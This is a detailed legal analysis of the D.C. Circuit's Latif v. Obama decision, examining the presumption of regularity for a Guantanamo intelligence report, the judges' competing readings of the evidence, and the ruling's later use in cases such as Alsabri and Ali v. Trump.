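Brown had said that a prisoner could also benefit from the presumption by relying on a government record that supported his story. The obvious record for Latif was his intake form of 31 December 2001, which noted "medical papers". A second government document, by an unknown author, records that he had no passport or weapon when he surrendered.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the government argued that the form's entry showed only that Latif had told the official about the papers, not that he had them. It pointed to a custody record for his Pakistani money as evidence that he had arrived with nothing else. Kennedy rejected the argument because Latif might have had other things with him when the Pakistanis took him, and the government had produced nothing to contradict its own documents.

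emptywheel thought this argument undermined the government's case for a presumption. The army's manual tells the soldiers who capture a prisoner to label his documents and send them on with him, and tells intelligence screeners to examine them. If the screener simply wrote down what Latif told him, he may not have followed the manual. The government was therefore suggesting that one of its own officials had not done his job properly, while asking the court to presume that the officials behind the Report had done theirs. The blogger added that a screener would have had to rely on Latif's word only if the Pakistanis had not sent his belongings on properly. That would be a reason to doubt the earlier stage of his detention, when officials interviewed him for the Report.

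The criticism of the government is fair, although a manual for screeners doesn't prove that this one followed it. Brown did not adopt the government's argument, and she relied on the same form herself when she noted that Latif was divorced.

Her ruling was still much less even-handed in practice than it sounds. The form also records that Latif said he had gone to Pakistan for treatment of an ear problem and denied any affiliation with al Qaeda. Presuming the form accurate would show only that he said these things, while presuming the Report accurate gave the government a confession.

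Remes and colleagues called the benefit to prisoners "illusory" because a prisoner who relied on his own recorded words still had to show that they were credible. A prisoner might gain more from a record of something an official had seen, such as a weapon in someone else's hands. The medical papers were close to such a record, but they showed only that Latif had a reason to seek treatment, not what he did in Kabul.

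### The people in both stories

Most of the people in the Report also appear in Latif's statements to later interrogators, often in different roles.

| In the Report | In Latif's other statements | When officials recorded the other version |
|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim al-Alawi, who talked about jihad and took him to the Taliban | Ibrahim Aliwee, a charity worker who offered free treatment | March 2002 |
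| Abu Fazl, a Taliban commander | Abdul Fadel, an imam | December 2001, March 2002 |
| Abu Hudayfa of Kuwait, whom he met with the Taliban | Awba of Kuwait, a teacher | March 2002 |
| Abu Hafs of Saudi Arabia, whom he met with the Taliban | Hafs or Hafz of Saudi Arabia, a teacher | March 2002 |
| Abu Bakr of the United Arab Emirates or Bahrain, whom he met with the Taliban | Abu Bakr of the Arab Emirates, a teacher | March or April 2002 |
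| Taqi Allah, an Afghan guide | Taqi Ullah, an Afghan guide | March 2002 |

Brown thought these matches were the main reason Latif's story was hard to believe. She compared him to Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*, whose dream turns the farmhands she knows into the Scarecrow, the Tin Man and the Cowardly Lion. In her view, Latif told the truth in his first interview and then, once his freedom depended on it, gave the same people innocent jobs. She asked how likely it was that his charity worker and his imam happened to have almost the same names as a known Taliban recruiter and a known Taliban commander.

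The matches are strong evidence against one of Latif's explanations, that the whole incriminating paragraph came from another prisoner. If it had, the names in it should not have fitted Latif's own account so well. Someone could still have mixed a few details from another man's interview into Latif's, but his claim to the tribunal was broader than that.

The matches are much weaker evidence that Latif served with the Taliban. The names would also match if he described an imam and some teachers and the officials misunderstood who they were. Tatel made this point and noted that nobody disputed that the names sounded similar. Fazl is the Persian form of the Arabic name Fadl. An interviewer who had heard of a Taliban commander called Fazl might easily have assumed that a prisoner who mentioned an Abdul Fadel near Kabul meant that commander.

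The intake form helps Latif on this point. The official who filled it out wrote that Abdul Fadel had welcomed people at a mosque, so Latif was describing this man as part of a mosque within days of the interview behind the Report. He did not invent the imam months later at Guantanamo, though he could have confessed and then changed his story within those days.

Brown mistakenly wrote that Latif gave his more innocent account in March 2002, "more than a year after" the interview on which the Report was based. Henderson and Kennedy both dated the Report to late December 2001, and Brown also wrote that the Pakistanis caught Latif in late 2001. The summary of the later interview is dated 6 March 2002, about ten weeks after the Report.

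A related passage in her opinion has similar problems. She wrote that Latif told interrogators "more than a year after his capture" that he had flown to Karachi in early 2001 and spent five months at the religious center. She did not date that interview, but several of its details match the March 2002 interview. Both sides agreed that he left Yemen in August 2001, and he fled Kabul that November, so he could have spent only about three months at the center.

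The correct dates make it harder to see Latif's account as a story he developed during a long imprisonment, but these slips do not decide the case, and Brown did not rest her conclusion on the length of the gap. The slips also show that a wrong date can survive in a document that several careful people have read.

### What the later interviews corroborated

Kennedy said that nothing corroborated the incriminating statements as they applied to Latif. Brown replied that later evidence had corroborated the Report's fundamentals "time and again". Both statements are defensible because they refer to different parts of the Report.

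Brown relied mainly on what Latif told his interrogators at Guantanamo. Latif confirmed his village, his mother's name, his only earlier trip abroad and his route through Sana'a, Karachi and Quetta. He also said that Ibrahim had met him at a mosque in Kandahar and put him up in his family's house for three days. A custody record confirmed the 4,000 rupees in his pocket, which he said were worth about $60. This evidence shows that officials interviewed the right man and recorded much of what he said correctly, but it does not place him in a training camp or on the front line.

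Tatel thought the missing evidence mattered because American courts have long distrusted uncorroborated confessions. He cited *Smith v. United States* (1954), which repeats the rule that a court may not convict a defendant on his uncorroborated confession alone. The D.C. Circuit had not adopted that rule for Guantanamo cases, and Brown pointed to earlier decisions in which it upheld detention based almost entirely on a prisoner's own words. She also wrote that Latif's statements were not quite the only corroboration, but the rest is redacted.

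The later interviews may not have been fully independent. On 29 May 2002 a Defense Department employee and an FBI agent wrote separate reports of the same interview with Latif. The blogger emptywheel noted that the Defense Department's report gave Latif's age at the time of his head injury as sixteen, while the FBI's gave it as fourteen. The blogger suspected that the Defense Department employee had also made his report consistent with an earlier intelligence brief, which he cited. If interrogators took details from older reports, agreement between the reports would be weaker evidence. But the matching names in the March 2002 report were probably not copied from the Report, since someone copying them would have been more likely to copy the spellings and roles as well.

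The government first cited the differences between the May 2002 reports as evidence that Latif kept changing his story. According to Remes and colleagues, it dropped the argument when someone pointed out that both reports seemed to describe the same interview. The lawyers also said that the English transcript of Latif's tribunal hearing contained words he had never spoken, which an expert translator confirmed by listening to the recording. Brown counted inconsistencies in Latif's reported statements against him, but at least some inconsistencies in his file came from the people writing down what he said.

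Other discrepancies are harder to explain that way. Brown noted that Latif had reportedly given different accounts of where he stayed (with a doctor in Kabul or at the religious center) and where he was arrested (at the border or in a hospital). Latif told the tribunal that he had been in the Jordanian hospital for five days, but said three months in his declaration. Tatel replied that the core of the story had stayed the same, and quoted a Defense Department investigator who wrote in June 2004 that Latif's statements had "been relatively consistent".

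Kennedy excused the smaller contradictions in Latif's statements because their fundamentals had not changed. Brown excused the Report's mistakes for much the same reason, and complained that Kennedy had not. Wittes, working from the heavily redacted version of Brown's opinion, thought she and Henderson had dismissed the Report's errors while reading every inconsistency in Latif's story against him. The fuller text supports this in places. Brown treated different spellings as unimportant when linking Latif's imam to a Taliban commander, but counted the different names Latif gave for Ibrahim's charity as contradictions.

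### Ibrahim and the road to Kabul

The Report would be more believable if Ibrahim was Abu Khalud, as the government theorized, because Abu Khalud had sent other Yemenis to fight. Brown thought a translator or note-taker could easily have turned "Ba'alawi", Abu Khalud's surname, into "Alawi". Tatel answered that seven of the eight prisoners who discussed the facilitator called him Abu Khalud or Ba'alawi, never Alawi. The eighth said Alawi, but Kennedy had disbelieved him in another case. Latif's lawyers suggested that the eighth prisoner might have had trouble pronouncing the letter B, since he also said "Rahim" for Ibrahim.

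A 2002 intelligence report that Latif himself submitted as an exhibit weakens his argument about the name. The report, based on information from a prisoner at Bagram in Afghanistan, concerns an "Ibrahim «Alawi»" also known as "Abu «Khulut»", so at least one official had written the facilitator's name without the first syllable. Brown's explanation of the difference is plausible, but a court that accepts it must also accept that interrogation reports often get names wrong, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that they are accurate.

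The descriptions favored Latif, though not as clearly as Tatel implied. Latif's Ibrahim came from Ibb and had a son and a daughter, while Abu Khalud reportedly came from Taiz, or led prayers there, and had a daughter. The Bagram prisoner said Abu Khalud had been shot in Bosnia and had a plastic plate in his skull, and another man described a round bullet scar on his forehead. But two other prisoners said he had no scars. Because the witnesses disagreed this much about Abu Khalud, a mismatch with Latif's description is weaker evidence that Latif was describing someone else. Kennedy reasonably found on this evidence that the government had not proved its theory.

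Brown also criticized Kennedy for giving no weight to Latif's route. The D.C. Circuit had held in *Uthman v. Obama* (2011) that traveling to Afghanistan by a distinctive route used by al Qaeda could be evidence of membership, and several Yemeni prisoners had, like Latif, gone through Karachi, Quetta and Kandahar. Tatel compared this argument to a drug case in which the government points out that the defendant drove north from Miami on Interstate 95, "a known drug route". Thousands of innocent people use that highway, so the fact proves almost nothing. The route would mean more if the defendant had taken an empty country road that smugglers used. Tatel thought the government had to show that Latif's route was like the country road and had not done so.

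Tatel also compared Latif's escape from Kabul with the facts of *Uthman*. The prisoner in that case was caught near Tora Bora, where most people at the time were fighters, with a group that included two confessed bodyguards of Osama bin Laden. Tatel found no evidence that Latif had been at Tora Bora, and Latif told interrogators that only his guide went with him to the border. According to the Report, Latif passed through Jalalabad, a city of more than 160,000 people by a 2006 estimate.

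Brown called Tatel's suggestion that civilians also used the escape route "bold speculation", because the record contained no evidence of it. But the record did not show that only fighters used the route either, and the government had the burden of proof. Taking the route was evidence that a traveler was a fighter only if fighters were more likely than other people to take it. Neither side gave the court figures for judging how much more likely they were.

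Latif's route has some value as evidence despite Tatel's highway comparison, since a young Yemeni arriving in Kandahar in August 2001 was surely a more unusual traveler than a driver on a Florida highway. But the route does little to show which account was true, because Latif went the same way in both.

### Could innocent statements have become a confession?

Tatel tried to explain how officials could have got so much right and still misunderstood the most important part by comparing the process to the game of telephone, where the final phrase differs from the original but is still recognizable. He suggested that Latif could have described a charity worker who encouraged him to travel, an Islamic center whose imam was called Abdul Fadel, and three teachers he met there. As his words passed from the interpreter to the note-taker and the writer, the charity worker could have become a recruiter,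 the imam a commander and the teachers soldiers, just as Latif's head became his friend's hand. Tatel also suggested that officials who had trouble following Latif might have filled the gaps with "what [they] expected to hear". Redactions hide much of that passage in his dissent, but as emptywheel noticed, Brown quoted it in her reply.

Brown thought it "almost inconceivable" that ordinary mistakes could have produced the Report's incriminating detail. She listed five admissions:

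- Ibrahim talked to Latif about jihad.
- Ibrahim took him to the Taliban.
- The Taliban gave him weapons training.
- They put him on the front line north of Kabul.
- He stayed there under Abu Fazl until the Taliban retreated and Kabul fell.

She asked what innocent statements could have turned into these, and why officials would have made mistakes in the incriminating parts but correctly recorded Latif's village and his mother's name. She also joked that a good game of telephone needs more than four players. She thought that officials filling in gaps with what they expected from a Taliban fighter would not have added that he "never fired a shot".

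That last detail supports her less than she believed, because it fits both accounts. Latif probably did say that he had seen many people killed but had never fired a shot. A civilian who had lived through the bombing of Kabul might well say this if asked whether he had fought, and a recruit might say the same thing to make his service sound harmless.

It is also unsurprising that the simple facts came through better than the story. A prisoner can give his mother's name or his village in a word or two, and an interviewer can ask him to repeat it. Explaining why he went to Kabul and who the people around him were takes longer and leaves more room for misunderstanding. The route is a partial exception, because the officials recorded that part of the story correctly, but it too consists largely of place names.

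Brown's list of five admissions makes an accident look less likely than it may have been, because mistakes about them would not have been independent. An interviewer who wrongly decided that Latif's religious center belonged to the Taliban could have misread everything Latif then said about who took him there, who was in charge and when he left. If each admission had a one in ten chance of being a mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance that all five were wrong would be one in 100,000. If one misunderstanding caused all five mistakes, the chance could be close to that of the misunderstanding itself.

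The word "Taliban" may even have encouraged such a mistake, because it comes from an Arabic word for a student, and Latif said he had stayed among students and teachers of religion. No public evidence shows that the word confused anyone in his interview, but a mention of students is one answer to Brown's question about what innocent statement could have put him with the Taliban.

The weapons training is much harder to explain. An interpreter might confuse religious instruction with military training, but Tatel's theory also requires an official to have assumed that the training involved weapons and recorded this as something Latif said. An official who was already convinced that he was interviewing a fighter could have done this without dishonesty, but it is more than a mishearing, and Brown was right to press the point.

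Her own explanation is simpler, since it assumes that Latif said what the officials wrote and later took it back. It easily accounts for the training and the matching names, but it accounts less easily for the medical papers and requires Latif to have changed his story within days. Tatel's explanation fits the papers, the names and the known mistakes, but it depends on officials having supplied the most damaging detail themselves.

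Neither explanation is far-fetched. In a passage that emptywheel quoted to criticize it, Wittes wrote after Latif's death that the visible evidence did not suggest to him that Latif had "no meaningful connection to enemy forces". He also thought that Kennedy might have misread the evidence and that the D.C. Circuit might still have been wrong to overturn him. The public evidence is close enough for a judge's starting assumption to matter a great deal. Without one, a judge could reasonably find that the government has not proved its case, but if required to start by accepting the Report, the same judge could reasonably find that Latif has not disproved it.

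### The interview notes

During the appeal, the government said that it had found the interviewers' notes and that they confirmed the Report. The notes could have helped settle the dispute, but Brown did not describe their contents in the public text of her opinion or rely on them to uphold the Report. She gave them as one reason for sending the case back, and allowed the trial court to consider new evidence.

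The notes would be most useful for finding mistakes made in writing the Report. If the notes recorded a head injury, for example, the writer must have changed it to a hand injury. If they recorded weapons training, the writer did not add it. They might also include the interviewers' questions and show whether Latif volunteered the admissions or only agreed to what someone put to him. If officials interviewed several prisoners together or one after another, the notes might show whether the men's answers were mixed up.

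The interview notes would be much less useful for checking the interpreter. An interviewer who did not speak Arabic could write down only what the interpreter told him, so a mistranslated answer would appear in both the notes and the Report. The government's statement that the two documents agree therefore does not answer Latif's claim that his interviewers misunderstood him.

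## What the ruling required of trial and appeal judges

When a document has two reasonable explanations, the trial judge normally chooses between them and an appeal court leaves the choice alone. In the D.C. Circuit's decision, Judge Tatel called the majority's explanation of the Report "undoubtedly plausible" but still voted to uphold Judge Kennedy. Tatel thought his own explanation, based on the game of telephone, was also plausible, which was enough under clear-error review. Judge Brown accepted that the incriminating passages might all have been mistakes, but wrote that "the relevant question is whether that hypothesis is likely". Trial judges ask that question when they find facts, but Brown could ask it on appeal because she had concluded that Kennedy made mistakes of law.

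### From a question of fact to a question of law

The presumption legally required Kennedy, the trial judge, to accept the Report unless Latif rebutted it. An appeal court can correct a trial judge's failure to meet a legal requirement without deferring to that judge. If there had been no presumption, the appeal court would have had to decide whether a reasonable judge could have doubted the Report as Kennedy did.

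The change also affected how Brown treated Kennedy's reasons. Kennedy had inferred from the Report's mistakes that someone had summarized Latif's words incorrectly. Brown wrote that she "need not consider" whether this inference was clearly erroneous, because small mistakes of that kind could not overcome the presumption. Kennedy had also counted the lack of corroboration against the Report, which Brown took as a sign that he had failed to apply the presumption. Under clear-error review, both would have been ordinary judgments about the weight of the evidence.

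The appeal judges had to review Kennedy's findings for clear error, even though he had heard no live witnesses and they could read the same papers. The D.C. Circuit had applied that standard to findings based on documents in its 2010 *Awad* decision. Tatel also quoted the full court's 2001 ruling in the Microsoft antitrust case, in which the court recognized no standard of review between complete reconsideration and clear error, "not even for findings the court of appeals may consider sub-par".

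In Latif's request for Supreme Court review, Remes and colleagues asked, among other questions, whether an appeal court may substitute its own analysis of the evidence when it has not found clear error. Brown had not decided whether Kennedy's conclusion about the Report was clearly erroneous on the whole record, and wrote that the case did not yet require an answer to "that difficult question".

Judge Henderson thought Kennedy's refusal to believe the Report was clear error, and that Tatel had misunderstood that standard. An appeal court may reverse a finding even when some evidence supports it, so the court has to compare the evidence on both sides. She cited *Easley v. Cromartie* (2001), in which the Supreme Court found clear error although the record contained "a modicum of evidence" for the trial court's conclusion. She also relied on an older decision that found clear error where testimony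 conflicted with documents written at the time.

Henderson described the standard correctly, but it is harder to meet than her use of it suggests. The comparison must leave the appeal judge firmly convinced that the trial judge was wrong, not just inclined to prefer the other side's evidence. In Latif's case, the documents from the time also supported both sides, because his intake form, dated within days of the Report, supported his medical story.

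### Credible or merely plausible

Brown also criticized Kennedy for never deciding whether he believed Latif. He had called Latif's story "plausible" and "not incredible", but she pointed out that a story can be both and still be very unlikely. To overcome the presumption, the story had to be credible, which she took to mean probably true.

Brown found the same caution throughout Kennedy's reasoning. He rejected the government's claim that Latif "must be lying" but did not find that Latif was telling the truth. He thought some inconsistencies "may be" mistranslations, and that Latif "might" have sought treatment for his injury. In Brown's view, Kennedy had acted like an appeal judge by asking only whether someone else could reasonably believe Latif, which left the D.C. Circuit with no finding of fact to review.

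Latif's lawyers answered that Kennedy had believed Latif without using the word "credible", and that he did not need to believe him anyway, because the Report was too weak to prove the government's case. Brown rejected the first argument because of Kennedy's guarded wording. She rejected the second because Kennedy had given Latif's story as one of his reasons for doubting the Report, and nothing showed that he would have reached the same result without it.

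Wittes agreed that judges should decide whether a detainee is credible, but thought Brown had made a "weird fetish" of particular words. He thought Kennedy had plainly found Latif credible, and suspected that Brown and Henderson would have understood equally guarded language if Kennedy had used it to disbelieve Latif. Tatel read less into Kennedy's ruling than Wittes did. He agreed with Brown that Kennedy had not found Latif's account more likely true than false, but argued that Kennedy had given it "at least some weight", and that this was enough.

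Tatel thought that, because the government had the burden of proof, a judge could partly believe a detainee's account and consider it along with other doubts about the government's evidence. If all of this left the government's case less than probably true, the detainee should win. In Tatel's view, requiring the judge to find the account probably true would "inappropriately shift the burden of proof to Latif".

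An invented example shows how such doubts combine. Suppose a judge begins by thinking that reports of a certain kind are right about their main point 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. The judge then learns three things about one report:

- It contains visible mistakes, which are twice as common in reports that get the main point wrong.
- Nothing corroborates it, which is one and a half times as likely if the main point is wrong.
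- The detainee tells a consistent story with some support, which is also one and a half times as likely if the main point is wrong.

| What the judge has considered | Odds that the main point is right | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the kind of report | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| The mistakes as well | 4 to 2 | 67% |
| The lack of corroboration as well | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| The detainee's story as well | 4 to 4.5 | 47% |

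The government loses here only when the judge combines all three doubts. The calculation assumes that the doubts are independent. If two of them rested on the same fact, the judge would have to avoid counting that fact twice.

The detainee in this example can win even if the judge doesn't believe his story. There is a 53% chance that the report is wrong, but that includes the chance that he traveled for a reason neither side described. If the judge puts that chance at 10%, the detainee's story is 43% likely to be true. Neither side's account is then probably true, and the government should lose because it has the burden of proof.

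A judge who followed Brown's rule strictly would reach the opposite result. The judge would disregard the detainee's story because it is not credible, and the lack of corroboration because a presumptively accurate report does not need any. Only the mistakes would count against the report, leaving it 67% likely to be right.

Brown's criticism of Kennedy's wording was still partly fair. A trial judge who relies on a detainee's story should explain how far he believes it, so that an appeal court can check his reasoning. But Kennedy could have done that by writing that the story was less than probable and still raised a serious doubt. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2010), he also wrote that he would not find it "more likely than not" that the government's allegations were true, which was the comparison that mattered most for the burden of proof.

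### The evidence as a whole

About a week before Kennedy's decision, the D.C. Circuit had ruled in *Al-Adahi v. Obama* that trial judges must consider the evidence against a detainee together rather than dismiss each item because it proves too little alone. Brown held that Kennedy had broken this rule by explaining away some suspicious details one at a time and ignoring others. She treated this legal error as a separate reason to vacate his order.

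Her clearest example was Kennedy's statement that the timing of Latif's departure from Kabul was "not sufficient to create an inference" that Latif had been fighting. The trial judge in *Al-Adahi* had used similar words about one item after another, including the prisoner's attendance at an al Qaeda training camp. Tatel replied that Kennedy's sentence came in the middle of a longer discussion of whether Latif's story was believable, and that Kennedy had then considered how all the evidence affected the Report. Tatel's reading was better because Kennedy was answering a specific government argument about the date.

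Brown also complained that Kennedy had not mentioned some of the evidence. Appeal courts usually assume that a trial judge has considered the whole record even if his opinion leaves things out. Brown acknowledged departing from this practice and explained that Latif's case was unusual because one man had supplied both the incriminating and the innocent account. Tatel thought the trial judge deserved more deference in a case that depended so heavily on credibility.

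Tatel compared Brown's list of omissions with Kennedy's opinion and found that Kennedy had discussed nearly everything on it. He called the rest "a handful of tertiary items plucked from thousands of pages". Latif's route to Afghanistan shows why the two judges could disagree about what Kennedy had considered. When setting out the government's case, Kennedy described how other recruits had taken the same route. He did not return to it specifically in the public text of his findings, where he wrote only in general terms about evidence concerning other detainees. Brown concluded that Kennedy had not considered the route at all, while Tatel concluded that he had considered it and given it little weight.

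In *Al-Madhwani v. Obama* (2011), the D.C. Circuit gave more deference to a trial judge who ruled for the government. That judge had relied on two detainees' interrogation summaries without mentioning that the summaries contradicted each other in places. The appeal court upheld his decision because resolving such discrepancies was a trial judge's job. Kennedy had at least discussed the main inconsistencies in Latif's story, so it is difficult to see why his opinion deserved less deference.

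Brown was right that a judge should not discard evidence just because it falls short of proof, and Tatel overstated one part of his defense. Tatel imagined a burglary trial in which a witness saw a man of the defendant's build leaving the scene, and wrote that a judge who decides the man was someone else can set the testimony aside. That is right if the judge is sure, but if he thinks there is a 30% chance that the man was the defendant, the testimony is still some evidence of guilt, and several such items could add up to a strong case.

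By the same principle, a detainee's account that the judge thinks is 43% likely to be true should also count for something. Tatel cited the D.C. Circuit's whole-evidence rule to support giving Latif's story some weight. Brown wrote that details too weak to prove anything alone "may tip the balance of probability", but she required Latif's account to be credible before it could overcome the Report. She could answer that a presumption is supposed to make one side's evidence count for more. In that case, the unequal treatment comes from the presumption, and the whole-evidence rule does not justify it.

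### Latif's decision not to testify

Latif gave the court a written declaration but chose not to testify at the hearing in June 2010. Brown wrote that if he again declined to testify, the trial judge could treat his silence as a reason to doubt him. The Fifth Amendment protects criminal defendants from this inference, but habeas is a civil proceeding, and in civil cases a judge may count a party's silence against him. Latif argued that it made no sense to give a man seeking release from military detention less protection than a criminal defendant. Brown replied that the difference came from the Fifth Amendment, and that a Guantanamo prisoner was not entitled to all the safeguards of a criminal trial.

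Latif also pointed out that the government had called no witnesses. Brown thought this "misses the point" because Latif, unlike the official who drafted the Report, had a reason to lie. But a lawyer can question even an honest official about mistakes. Someone who took part in the interview could have explained who translated, who took notes and how the Report came to mention an injured hand.

Remes and colleagues say it was wrong to claim that Latif had refused to testify, since he had submitted the declaration and the government never asked to cross-examine him about it. The government's failure to ask weakens Brown's argument that Latif had avoided cross-examination, but it does not remove the inference altogether, because he could have offered to answer questions.

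Silence is useful evidence of lying only if a liar is more likely than an honest man to stay silent. Henderson unintentionally gave a reason to doubt this in Latif's case. She argued that testifying could only hurt him. If he repeated his declaration, the judge would have to disbelieve him again. If he changed his story, the inconsistency would count against him, and if he added details, the judge could ask why he had left them out before. She wrote that a new hearing would only "give Latif a shovel". But if testifying would have hurt even an honest prisoner, an honest prisoner with a competent lawyer might well have stayed silent, so Latif's silence is weak evidence that he was lying.

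### Three ways to decide the appeal

| Judge | What the judge would have done | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | Vacate Kennedy's order and have the trial court weigh the evidence again | Kennedy made legal errors, and new evidence might help |
| Henderson | Reverse and deny Latif's petition | A reasonable judge could reach only one conclusion on the evidence |
| Tatel | Uphold Kennedy's order | Kennedy made no legal error and no clear factual error |

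Henderson voted with Brown to send the case back to the trial court, although she thought more fact-finding would be "a waste of time and judicial resources". Her vote gave Brown a majority for the remand, but only Brown considered it the best result.

Henderson and Tatel both relied on *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), where the Supreme Court explained that when a trial judge's findings rest on a legal mistake, an appeal court should normally send the case back, unless the record permits only one answer. Henderson thought the exception applied to Latif. Tatel thought it plainly did not, because the evidence depended on credibility and on the inferences a judge drew from the Report's mistakes. He wrote that even if the presumption was correct, the majority should have let Latif try to rebut it in the trial court.

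The majority instead held that neither the Report's flaws nor the outside evidence rebutted the presumption. Tatel wrote that the court had called "the game in the government's favor". He thought Henderson might be right that a remand would be pointless, since the trial judge would have little left to decide if he had to presume the Report accurate and Latif's evidence could not rebut that presumption.

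Brown, by contrast, wrote that she had not reached a final conclusion and was "reluctant to reach the merits" before the trial judge had applied the correct law. She wrote that the evidence presented "a closer question" than in *Al-Adahi* and the detainee cases the court had reversed since. Lyle Denniston accepted this account in his report for SCOTUSblog, describing the remand as a chance to consider whether Latif had offered enough evidence to offset the presumption.

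Parts of Brown's opinion make that hard to accept. She wrote that Latif "cannot meet" even a preponderance standard for rebuttal, so a new finding, on the same evidence, that his story was probably true would have contradicted her. She also wrote that the appeals court could not have upheld even a clear finding that the Ibrahim in Latif's story was not the al Qaeda recruiter, because Kennedy had ignored related evidence.

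The remand could still have changed the outcome if the evidence changed, since Latif could testify and the trial court could examine the interview notes. But the government said that the notes supported the Report, and Henderson had already explained why she would not believe Latif's testimony. On the existing record, Tatel was right that the majority had left Latif almost no way to win, although, as Brown said, her opinion had not formally ended his case.

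Wittes opposed the presumption, but he thought that once the D.C. Circuit had adopted one, it should have let Kennedy decide whether Latif had rebutted it. He argued that if the question was close enough to trouble a judge of Tatel's quality, Kennedy should have had "the first crack" at it. Wittes admitted that he could not read the ten blacked-out pages in which Brown explained her reasons. The fuller text released in 2012 strengthens his argument, because her reasons are largely judgments about what a note-taker might mishear, how a recruiter might operate and why a prisoner might change his story. Those are questions for a trial judge, and Kennedy had not yet considered them with the presumption in mind.

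## How courts have used the ruling in later Guantanamo cases

On 12 January 2012 Latif's lawyers, Remes and colleagues, asked the Supreme Court to review the D.C. Circuit's decision. Their first question was whether a prisoner still has the "meaningful opportunity" that *Boumediene* guarantees if a trial judge must presume that intelligence reports are accurate. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on 11 June 2012 and gave no reasons, which left the D.C. Circuit's ruling in force without endorsing it.

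The trial court was then supposed to reweigh all the evidence and apply the presumption, but Latif died at Guantanamo on 8 September 2012 before it did so. The military's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide by an overdose of prescription medication. No judge decided whether the interview notes confirmed the Report, or whether new evidence could have rebutted the presumption in his case.

The presumption still applied after Latif's death because the ruling binds the trial judges in Washington who hear Guantanamo petitions, as well as later three-judge panels of the D.C. Circuit. But in the main later appeals, the government had more evidence against the prisoners than a summary of one interview, so it is often hard to tell whether the presumption made a difference.

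### Appeals the government won on other evidence

On 24 October 2011, ten days after deciding *Latif*, the D.C. Circuit heard the appeal of Mashour Alsabri, another Yemeni, whose journey resembled Latif's. He went through Karachi, Quetta and Kandahar, later left the front north of Kabul for Jalalabad, and crossed into Pakistan, where the authorities caught him in early 2002. Most of the evidence came from reports of his interrogations. According to those reports, he had stayed at guesthouses run by the Taliban and al Qaeda and had gone to the battle lines with the permission of one of Osama bin Laden's lieutenants.

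In the D.C. Circuit's *Alsabri v. Obama* (2012), Judge Merrick Garland upheld Alsabri's detention for a unanimous panel without mentioning *Latif* or any presumption. He asked only whether the trial judge had clearly erred in finding the reports reliable. The trial judge had trusted them because Alsabri was describing his own experiences in specific detail and there was no evidence of undue coercion. Alsabri had also repeated many of the admissions in several interrogations, and other prisoners' statements corroborated them.

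Alsabri's lawyers raised an objection like Latif's. One of several reports recorded that the lieutenant had at first refused Alsabri's request to go to the front because he had no weapons training. Since the lieutenant later agreed, the trial judge inferred that Alsabri had trained in the meantime. The lawyers suggested that a translator had made a mistake, or that the interrogators had misunderstood Alsabri or misread their own notes. Garland replied that a lawyer's speculation could not make it unreasonable to rely on the report, particularly when Alsabri had never filed a declaration denying that he made the request. He gave a similar answer when they suggested that interrogators had added the words about helping Taliban fighters.

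This reasoning shows that a court can reject a vague complaint about translation without relying on the presumption of regularity. A prisoner who says nothing about what he told his interrogators gives the judge little reason to doubt their reports. Latif had filed a sworn declaration, so Garland's answer would not have settled his case.

The government's evidence also included captured papers. One appeared to be Alsabri's application to an al Qaeda training camp, which gave "Jihad" as his plan after training. Others, from a 92-page collection, listed a student of communications and anti-aircraft missiles who had the same alias as Alsabri. Alsabri objected that the alias was as common as "Bob, from New York", but the D.C. Circuit accepted the trial judge's finding that names, dates and personal details in the papers matched him. When he challenged the collection's reliability, the government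 produced a Defense Intelligence Agency record of where coalition forces had captured it.

The D.C. Circuit issued *Alsabri* on 27 April 2012, the same day it released the fuller text of *Latif*. The trial judge had ruled before *Latif* and had found the reports reliable without the presumption, so the panel could uphold his decision under the older cases. Garland's silence about the presumption therefore does not show that he disagreed with it.

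The case against Obaydullah, an Afghan, included physical evidence. The government accused him of hiding 23 anti-tank mines on his property and carrying a notebook with wiring diagrams for a remote-control detonator. A presumption about interrogators' records could bear on what a prisoner said about such objects, but it could not prove that they existed or belonged to him. *D.C. Circuit Rules in Obaydullah* (Wittes, 2012) reported that the court rejected his appeal in August 2012 in an unsigned opinion, and that Judge David Sentelle dissented because he thought Obaydullah had filed too late for the court to have jurisdiction. Obaydullah then tried to reopen the case with new evidence. He lost again in January 2014, in a judgment that *D.C. Circuit on Obaydullah* (Wakeman, 2014) called "exceedingly brief".

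### *Ali v. Trump*

Other prisoners argued that the presumption itself was unconstitutional. Abdul Razak Ali, an Algerian, relied on the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which forbids the government to take away a person's liberty without due process of law. American and Pakistani forces captured him in March 2002 in a four-bedroom guesthouse in Faisalabad, Pakistan, where he had spent 18 days with the al Qaeda facilitator Abu Zubaydah and several of Zubaydah's men. He lost his first habeas case in 2011 and the appeal in 2013.

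In January 2018, Ali and several other prisoners filed new petitions. Ali argued that due process required clear and convincing evidence for such a long detention, and that it barred both hearsay and a presumption in favor of the government's documents. The trial court held that the Due Process Clause did not protect Guantanamo prisoners. It added that even if the clause applied, the D.C. Circuit's earlier decisions foreclosed all three arguments.

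On appeal in *Ali v. Trump* (2020), Judge Patricia Millett of the D.C. Circuit briefly rejected the objection to the presumption. She referred to the trial judge's original findings and wrote that it was "not at all clear" that anyone had used the presumption in Ali's case. She added that, in any event, the court had already granted the presumption to "certain government evidence" in *Latif*, and one three-judge panel cannot overrule another.

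Millett's first point mattered because the ruling against Ali rested mainly on where he was caught and with whom. According to the trial judge, Ali had also admitted when first questioned that he went to Afghanistan to fight the United States and its allies, but the judge treated this as further corroboration. If nobody had relied on the presumption, striking it down would not have helped Ali.

Her second point bound the panel but added no new argument for the presumption. She did not examine how often interrogation reports contain mistakes or how hard it is for a prisoner to expose them. *Latif* was also a limited guide to due process, because most of the court's Guantanamo cases had concerned the Constitution's Suspension Clause, which protects habeas corpus and was the basis of *Boumediene*. The full D.C. Circuit later acknowledged that it had "very little" precedent on what the Due Process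 Clause required.

Ali also argued that, after more than 17 years, his interest in freedom had grown stronger and the government's security interest weaker. Millett answered that the court had known from the start that these detentions might last as long as the hostilities. The passage of time could help either side in a dispute over the presumption. The government has had years to find interview notes and the people who wrote its reports, but those people will remember less each year.

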